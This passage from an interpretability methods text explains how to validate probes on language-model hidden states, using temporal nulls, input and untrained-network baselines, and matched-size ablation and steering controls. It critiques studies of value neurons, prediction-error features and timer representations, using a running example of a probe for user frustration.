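1. Regress each of $\mathbf{x}_i$, $\mathbf{x}_j$, $\mathbf{y}_i$ and $\mathbf{y}_j$ on $\mathbf{z}_i$ and $\mathbf{z}_j$ together, and keep the residuals, written with a tilde.
2. Using an association measure $V$, such as the correlation, compute
$$D = V(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i,\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_i) + V(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_j,\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_j) - V(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i,\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_j) - V(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_j,\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_i).$$

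Every regression has to include both control histories. If the researcher removed only $\mathbf{z}_i$, the scores from conversation $i$ would no longer depend on progress but those from conversation $j$ still would, making the comparison unfair.

Suppose each score history is a linear function of progress plus noise that is unrelated to progress or frustration. After the regressions, only the noise remains in the scores, and the researcher has processed it identically for both conversations. The two noise histories are therefore interchangeable, and exchanging them reverses the sign of $D$, so $D$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. For a simple p-value, the researcher can divide 40 conversations into 20 separate pairs and count the pairs with a positive $D$. If there are 16, the one-sided p-value is about 0.006.

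The noise can drift or jump at fixed turns, as long as it has the same distribution in every conversation. But the conversations must be independent and, in this version, equally long. The regression must also capture the whole effect of progress on the scores, including any nonlinear or delayed effects. If a completed step changes the score three turns later, the regression has to include progress from three turns earlier.

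The control variable also has to be measured accurately. Suppose the difficulty of the current step raises both the score and the frustration, and each also has independent noise with the same variance as difficulty. The two correlate at 0.5 with no direct link between them. If the researcher measures difficulty perfectly, the partial correlation is zero. If the measurement also has independent noise with the same variance as difficulty, the partial correlation is 0.33. A larger sample would make this leftover correlation more statistically significant without reducing it.

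### Telling the target from related variables

A probe might follow other variables besides time in place of its target. A frustration probe could respond to confusion, urgency or rudeness, just as neurons that represent policy can be mistaken for action-value neurons. To test *specificity*, the researcher also measures these alternatives and checks whether the probe matches its target better than it matches any of them.

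Martorell and Bianchi compared each of a model's ratings of its own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with the probes for all four states, read at the start of the model's answer to the rating question. The rating matched its own probe best in only 9 of 32 cases, and about 8 would be expected if the probes were assigned at random. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

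On average, a rating's association with its own probe was 0.08 lower than its strongest association with any of the other three probes. Chance alone would usually make this difference negative, because the largest of three noisy numbers will usually exceed a fourth of the same kind. Martorell and Bianchi therefore shuffled the assignment of probes to states within each model and recomputed the difference. The real assignment did better than the shuffled ones (p = 0.013). The ratings were thus somewhat specific to their own states, but not enough for a researcher to treat a wellbeing rating as a measure of wellbeing in particular.

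Overlap between the probes explains little of this result. The similarity of two probes' directions accounted for about 3% of the variation in how strongly a rating matched the wrong probe, and the correlation between their scores accounted for about 11%. The ratings also did not separate the model from the user. A model's rating of its own state was associated nearly as strongly with its rating of the user (0.27 to 0.38) as with its rating of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44).

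Stratification can separate a target variable from a single correlated variable. To check whether their probe might be detecting the model's confidence in its answer, Ben-Ami and colleagues divided one set of examples into six confidence bands. The probe still scored between 0.69 and 0.76 within the bands. It also scored 0.72 among questions that the model answered wrongly, so it was not just detecting correct answers.

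Some studies argue that a probe is specific to its variable because its weights point in a different direction from those of other probes. Elbadry and colleagues found that the weights of their probe for outdated facts were nearly perpendicular to those of probes for correctness and uncertainty, with cosines no larger than 0.14. This is weak evidence, because even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. A probe's weights can also point far from the direction in which its two classes differ, since some weights serve only to cancel noise. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the probe weights had a median cosine of 0.30 or less with an estimate of that direction, and they varied with the training questions.

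Correlations between the probes' scores are more informative. On test questions, the absolute correlation of the score for outdated facts was at most 0.12 with the correctness score and 0.20 with the uncertainty score. The corresponding check for a frustration probe would be to have the raters also score confusion and urgency in the same messages, then test whether the probe is significantly more strongly associated with frustration than with either of them.

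## Testing whether the network computes and uses the variable

Suppose the frustration probe's scores match the ratings from the same conversation better than ratings from other conversations, and the match survives controls for turn number, confusion and urgency. This is good evidence that a researcher can decode the user's frustration from the assistant's hidden states. Researchers often also claim that training produced the representation and that the network's behaviour depends on it, but these stronger claims need different controls.

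| Claim | Control | Result that would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher can decode frustration from the activity | Temporal null models, held-out conversations, position controls | Mismatched ratings or turn number alone give an equally good match |
| Training produced the representation | The same kind of probe on the raw text, on token embeddings or on an untrained network | The baseline probe does as well |
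| Behaviour depends on the representation | Changes of equal size to other parts of the activity | The other changes affect behaviour in the same way |

Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a unit that represents the current operating system might correlate with frustration by chance in one conversation. Removing that unit could still change the assistant's replies, but this would not show that the unit tracks frustration.

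### Baselines from the text and from untrained networks

Text often changes slowly. A user who is getting frustrated may write shorter messages and swear more over dozens of turns. A network computes its hidden states from the text, so these states can change slowly along with the user's frustration even if training has taught the network nothing about frustration.

The simplest baseline is a probe trained on message length and word counts. Another uses the average of the message's *token embeddings*, the vectors a language model looks up for each token before its first layer. A third is a new probe trained on the activity that the same text produces in a network with the same architecture but untrained weights.

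An untrained network can carry a lot of information about the past. In language models, an operation called attention combines information from earlier tokens, and before training it usually gives them all similar weight, so the hidden state contains something close to a running average of the text so far. After 1,000 tokens, one more token changes that average by only about a thousandth. If the user starts swearing at turn 100, the share of swear words in the average will rise gradually, and a probe could use it to predict rising frustration.

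Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed that decoding a variable from a network is no evidence that the network learned it. Earlier researchers had used linear probes to predict the locations of places from a language model's hidden states, and some readers had taken this as evidence that the model understood geography. Altmeyer and colleagues gave an untrained network data about places, including noisy coordinates and many irrelevant random numbers. A linear probe on its hidden layer roughly recovered the coordinates of places left out of the probe's training data, because the random weights had preserved information already in the input. This baseline is generous, since a language model usually receives a place's name and not its coordinates.

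The probe's score on the trained network is informative to the extent that it exceeds the baselines' scores, with all probes fitted on the same training conversations and scored on the same test conversations. Suppose the frustration probe explains 50% of the variance in frustration across new conversations, a word-count probe explains 40%, and a probe on an untrained network explains 35%. Training the network probably made frustration easier to decode, but much of the original result came from information easily read from the words. If the untrained network did equally well, the trained one might still have learned to represent frustration, but the probe's success would not be evidence that it had.

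Baselines can also be too powerful. Everything in the hidden states comes from the text and the network's weights, so another capable language model given the same text might perform as well as any probe. A useful baseline is too simple to infer the user's frustration from the text.

### Interpretability scores for random networks

Researchers often judge sparse-autoencoder features by *automated interpretability scores*. One language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short explanation, such as "mentions of error messages". In a common version, a language model is then given passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on them. The score is the AUROC of these judgements.

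*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether high interpretability scores require a trained network. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. A third version used the models' weights from before training.

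In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the randomised versions scored lower. The scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. A high score therefore seems to require that the same token always enters the network as the same vector, as it does even in an untrained network.

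The features differed in a way that the average score did not capture. In the randomised networks, each feature tended to be active on only one token or a few, which makes it easy to explain. In the trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features.

Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score is not enough to show that a feature reflects something the network learned. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained networks, or that trained and random networks have equally interesting features. The scores are not based on a match between two time series, so they need no temporal null. But even a feature with a clear explanation can correlate with frustration by chance.

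### Ablation and steering with matched controls

Researchers usually test whether behaviour depends on a representation by ablation or steering. *Ablation* removes part of the activity, for example by setting some units to zero. *Steering* adds a chosen direction $\mathbf{v}$ to the hidden state:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The researcher chooses when to intervene, so slow drift cannot explain the effect. They can continue the same conversation from turn 120 many times, half of them with the intervention, and compare the replies.

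However, almost any large enough change will disrupt a network, so the controls need to be equally large. Zeroing a set of units $S$ moves the hidden state by a distance of

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} h_i^2}.$$

Suppose a hidden state has 3,584 coordinates, one with a value of 100 and the rest with values of about 1 or −1. Zeroing 36 ordinary coordinates, or 1% of the total, moves the hidden state by about 6. If the 36 include the large coordinate, the distance is about 100. Many language models also rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each layer uses it, so removing the large coordinate would nearly double all the others. A random 1% of coordinates would probably miss the large one, making it a poor control for a set that includes it. A better control would use coordinates with activations similar to those being tested.

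Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, so a steering direction drawn uniformly at random will usually be one along which the activity hardly varies, and the network may be insensitive to it. A fairer control draws random directions using the covariance of the real activity, so that they resemble its natural variation, and scales them to the same length as $\mathbf{v}$.

A null distribution for a steering effect requires steering along many random directions. Suppose the assistant normally apologises in 20% of its replies, and steering towards frustration raises this to 45%. If the highest rate from steering along 99 random directions is 33%, the p-value is 0.01. The researcher should also steer along directions for other slow variables. For turn number, this could be the average hidden state late in conversations minus the average early on. If steering along it raises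 the apology rate to 42%, most of the effect is not specific to frustration. The two directions may overlap, since frustration usually rises with turn number. The researcher can subtract the overlapping part from the frustration direction and test what remains.

Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, used random directions drawn from the covariance to study *diffusion language models*, which start with a reply of only masked tokens and fill them in over many steps. The target variable was the fraction of the reply already filled in. For each of 100 levels of completion, the researchers averaged the hidden states at each layer. They steered the model by subtracting the average for the current level and adding the average for another.

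In the late layers of the model LLaDA, steering towards a more complete reply made its predictions more confident, and steering towards a less complete one made them less confident. Random changes of equal size had no consistent effect on confidence and changed the output probabilities about half as much. An effect that reverses with the direction of steering is better evidence that the model uses an internal estimate of progress than general damage to its output would be. But the average activations used to compute that direction differ in everything that changes as a reply fills in, including how predictable the remaining words are. The steering may therefore have changed confidence directly, without changing that estimate. Steering along a direction for confidence, computed from replies at the same level of completion, would help distinguish these explanations.

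The claim concerns a series over time, but Rulli and colleagues ran no temporal null. Swapping histories between replies would have helped little, because completion follows much the same course in every reply. The number of masks is also visible in the input, so decoding it takes little computation.

Steering in early layers had about the same effect as random changes. When Rulli and colleagues changed the activity at layer 6, later layers corrected most of the disturbance, and probe readings there gradually returned to their usual values except after some extreme changes. A failed intervention at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use a variable.

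### Value and prediction-error features in Llama 3

Some researchers have looked for value signals in language models, as others have studied action-value neurons in animals. *Value* here means the reward expected from the current point onwards. A *prediction error* is the difference between what happened and what was expected, and many learning algorithms use it to update their value estimates.

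In an early study, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a game in which it repeatedly chose left or right and received points. They fitted a standard learning algorithm to its choices and computed the algorithm's values and prediction errors at each step. Across all 80 layers, the sparse-autoencoder feature that best matched the prediction error had a correlation of 0.58 with it. In another task, Llama read records of artificial agents learning to cross a grid, and several features had correlations of at least 0.75 with the agents' prediction errors.

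These claims rest on time series, but the study ran no temporal null. For the grid task, Demircan and colleagues computed a second set of values from the same movements with random rewards. In most layers, the best features matched the real values better than the random-reward values. This control resembles a pseudosession, but the random rewards did not come from the process that generated the real ones. Real values change systematically as an agent learns its route, so a feature that only changed steadily over the task could also match them better than it matched the random-reward values.

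The study had 100 runs of the game and 50 agents in the grid, enough for session permutation. Even that test would not rule out related variables. Once an agent has learned the route, a square's value depends mostly on its distance from the goal, so a feature that tracked only distance would also match the agent's values.

Demircan and colleagues also tested behaviour by setting the best prediction-error feature to zero. Llama then scored fewer points, and its choices looked less like those of the learning algorithm. As a control, they removed the feature in the same layer that correlated least with the prediction error, and this did not make the choices less like the algorithm's. But a feature can have a low correlation because it is almost never active, and removing such a feature changes almost nothing. A better control would have been a feature that was as active as the prediction-error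 feature but unrelated to reward. The experiment therefore shows that the prediction-error feature mattered for the task, but it is weak evidence that the feature mattered because it carried a prediction error.

### The reward-subsystem study

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) defines value as the probability that a model will eventually answer correctly if it continues from the current text. Xu and colleagues trained probes, which were small two-layer networks, to predict this value from hidden states. They then ranked the hidden-state units by the size of the probe's weights on them. A probe restricted to the top 1% of units did about as well as one that used them all. They call these top units *value neurons*.

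The main decoding test takes one reading per question, before the model starts its answer, and checks whether that reading predicts success. If the questions are independent, slow change within an answer cannot inflate the result, so the test does not need a temporal null. Xu and colleagues did not run one.

An input baseline is more informative here. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. In the smallest model, question length did better on both sets. Xu and colleagues also used the number of units that gave the best AUROC in each case, which favours their method. The value neurons probably carry some information beyond length, but their advantage over it is small.

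To test whether the final stage of training created the value neurons, Xu and colleagues compared a base model with two versions that other groups had trained further by reinforcement learning. For each version, they divided the number of units in both its top 1% and the base model's top 1% by the number in either. The result was 0.28 for one version and 0.29 for the other, compared with about 0.005 expected by chance. Many of the units were therefore in place before reinforcement learning. Only a comparison with an untrained network could show whether earlier training produced them.

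Xu and colleagues ablated 1% of the units in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model by setting them to zero, then measured the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The unmodified model scored 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random units | Units from a next-token probe | Units with the largest weights | Units chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
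| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

The next-token probe had the same design as the value probe but predicted the next word. Its top units had almost no effect on accuracy, so a probe's most heavily weighted units are not always important to the network. Wanda, a method that uses both weights and activations to find important parts of a network, selected units that did substantial damage in layer 3.

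Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. They warn that the value neurons may overlap with coordinates with unusually large activations, and that probes trained on different samples of the model's answers may select different units. If the overlap is large, the random units are a poor control for the reasons given above.

They ran more controls in layer 2. Zeroing units known for *massive activations* left accuracy at 76.0%, and zeroing *rogue dimensions*, a few coordinates that dominate comparisons between hidden states, reduced it to 65.8%. Zeroing the value neurons reduced it to 37.0%. This is some evidence that large activations don't fully explain the drop in that layer. It doesn't apply to layer 5, where accuracy fell almost to zero. The best control would zero many sets of units from the same layer, each matched to the value neurons in number and activation but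 containing none of the units the value probe chose.

Xu and colleagues also found that ablating the value neurons in layer 2 hurt reasoning much more than factual recall. Accuracy fell by 40.2 percentage points on school mathematics and by 16.0 on science questions, whereas it rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another. This suggests that the ablation did not simply destroy the model.

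But the length of the answers could produce a similar pattern. Suppose the ablation causes a fatal mistake at one token in 400. About 47% of 300-token solutions would avoid such a mistake, compared with 99% of five-token answers. Small, general damage would then look like a specific loss of reasoning. A long task that does not require an estimate of success, such as copying or translating a passage, would be a useful comparison.

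### Units for prediction errors

Xu and colleagues also looked for units that follow prediction errors, which they call *dopamine neurons* by analogy with the brain cells that signal such errors. They divided each written solution into paragraphs. To estimate the value after a paragraph, they let the model finish the solution several times and counted how often it succeeded. The prediction error for paragraph $t$ was

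$$\delta_t = \gamma\,\hat V(s_t) - \hat V(s_{t-1}),$$

where $\hat V(s_t)$ is the estimated value after the paragraph and $\gamma$ is very close to 1. They trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs with errors larger than 0.3 in either direction. Averaged over all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the errors was 0.28.

This claim rests on time series, and the study reports no temporal null for it. The omission matters less here than it would for most slow variables, because true prediction errors have almost no autocorrelation. The current value already includes any later rise in the probability of success that the current text makes predictable. By the variance formula, even a very slow unit is therefore unlikely to match the errors by chance. Swapping the error histories between solutions to the same problem would still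 be a useful check.

A bigger concern is that a unit tracking only the current value, the probability of success, will also correlate with the prediction error. A paragraph that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 produces an error of +0.7 and a new value of 0.9, while one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.2 produces an error of −0.7 and a new value of 0.2. After a breakthrough, the value should stay high while the prediction error returns to zero, which would distinguish them. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, one unit's activity does fall back after a peak. But a few chosen solutions are weak evidence, and a regression on both the current value and the prediction error would test the claim across all solutions.

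Xu and colleagues used the probe to guide the model, generating four candidate paragraphs at each step and keeping the one with the highest probe score. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. This shows that the score contains information about progress, but not that the model itself uses that information, because an outside program made the choices.

### Shifting two timers

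In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) studied two variables that count time since an event. They wrote documents of 48 short sentences that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. One timer counted the sentences since the last change of language, and the other counted those since the last change of topic. Across ten models, linear decoders identified which of three values a timer had with 84–96% accuracy for the language timer and 40–53% for the topic timer, where chance was 33%.

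These claims rest on time series, but Zhang and Marin-Llobet ran no shift or surrogate test. Other parts of their design still provide good protection against slow drift. They started each schedule at a random point, removed trends over sentence position from the hidden states, tested the decoders on new documents, and used shuffled timer labels as a control for some analyses. Each timer also restarted every few sentences, so neither slow drift nor position could explain the decoding.

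Each timer also served as a control for the other. Zhang and Marin-Llobet removed the plane containing the average hidden states for the three values of the language timer, then trained new decoders. Accuracy for the language timer fell from 90% to 43%, while accuracy for the topic timer hardly changed. In a separate test, removing one timer's directions reduced the other's decoding performance by only 0.15% when the timers had three values, but by 4.9% for longer timers with 51 values.

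They then shifted hidden states from one timer value to another by adding the difference between the two averages. The decoder read the intended new value in 94.2% of cases, compared with 6.6% after random shifts of equal size. This looks like strong evidence of control over the timer, but it follows almost directly from how a linear decoder works. If $\boldsymbol\mu_i$ and $\boldsymbol\mu_j$ are the average hidden states for two timer values and $\mathbf{w}$ contains the decoder's weights for one of its scores, the shift changes that score by

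$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\boldsymbol\mu_j - \boldsymbol\mu_i),$$

which is the average difference in score between the two timer values. Any accurate linear decoder will usually respond to this shift as intended. A random direction, being nearly perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}$, usually has little effect. The result does show that averages from one set of documents work on another. But the calculation involves only the hidden state and the decoder, so it would come out the same if no later layer used the timer at all.

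A change in behaviour is stronger evidence because the rest of the network has to respond to the shift. Zhang and Marin-Llobet tested this by measuring how likely each model was to continue in English or German. In all ten trained models, these probabilities on ordinary text differed with position in the switching schedule, even when the last switch was equally recent. In an untrained network, the difference had the opposite sign.

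Shifting the language timer from 1 to 2 did not reproduce this effect. Compared with an equally large shift of the topic timer, it changed the log odds of the continuations by between −0.033 and +0.029. The difference was positive in five models and negative in the other five. The schedule itself changed the log odds by between 1.78 and 4.14.

The models may still use the timers. Zhang and Marin-Llobet changed the hidden state in the middle layer at the last token of a sentence, but later layers could still recompute the timer by attending to earlier sentences. Shifting the timer at several layers and tokens at once would be a stronger test. For the frustration probe, steering along the probe's direction has to change the assistant's replies more than an equal shift in turn number or topic does. A rise in the probe's own score is not enough.
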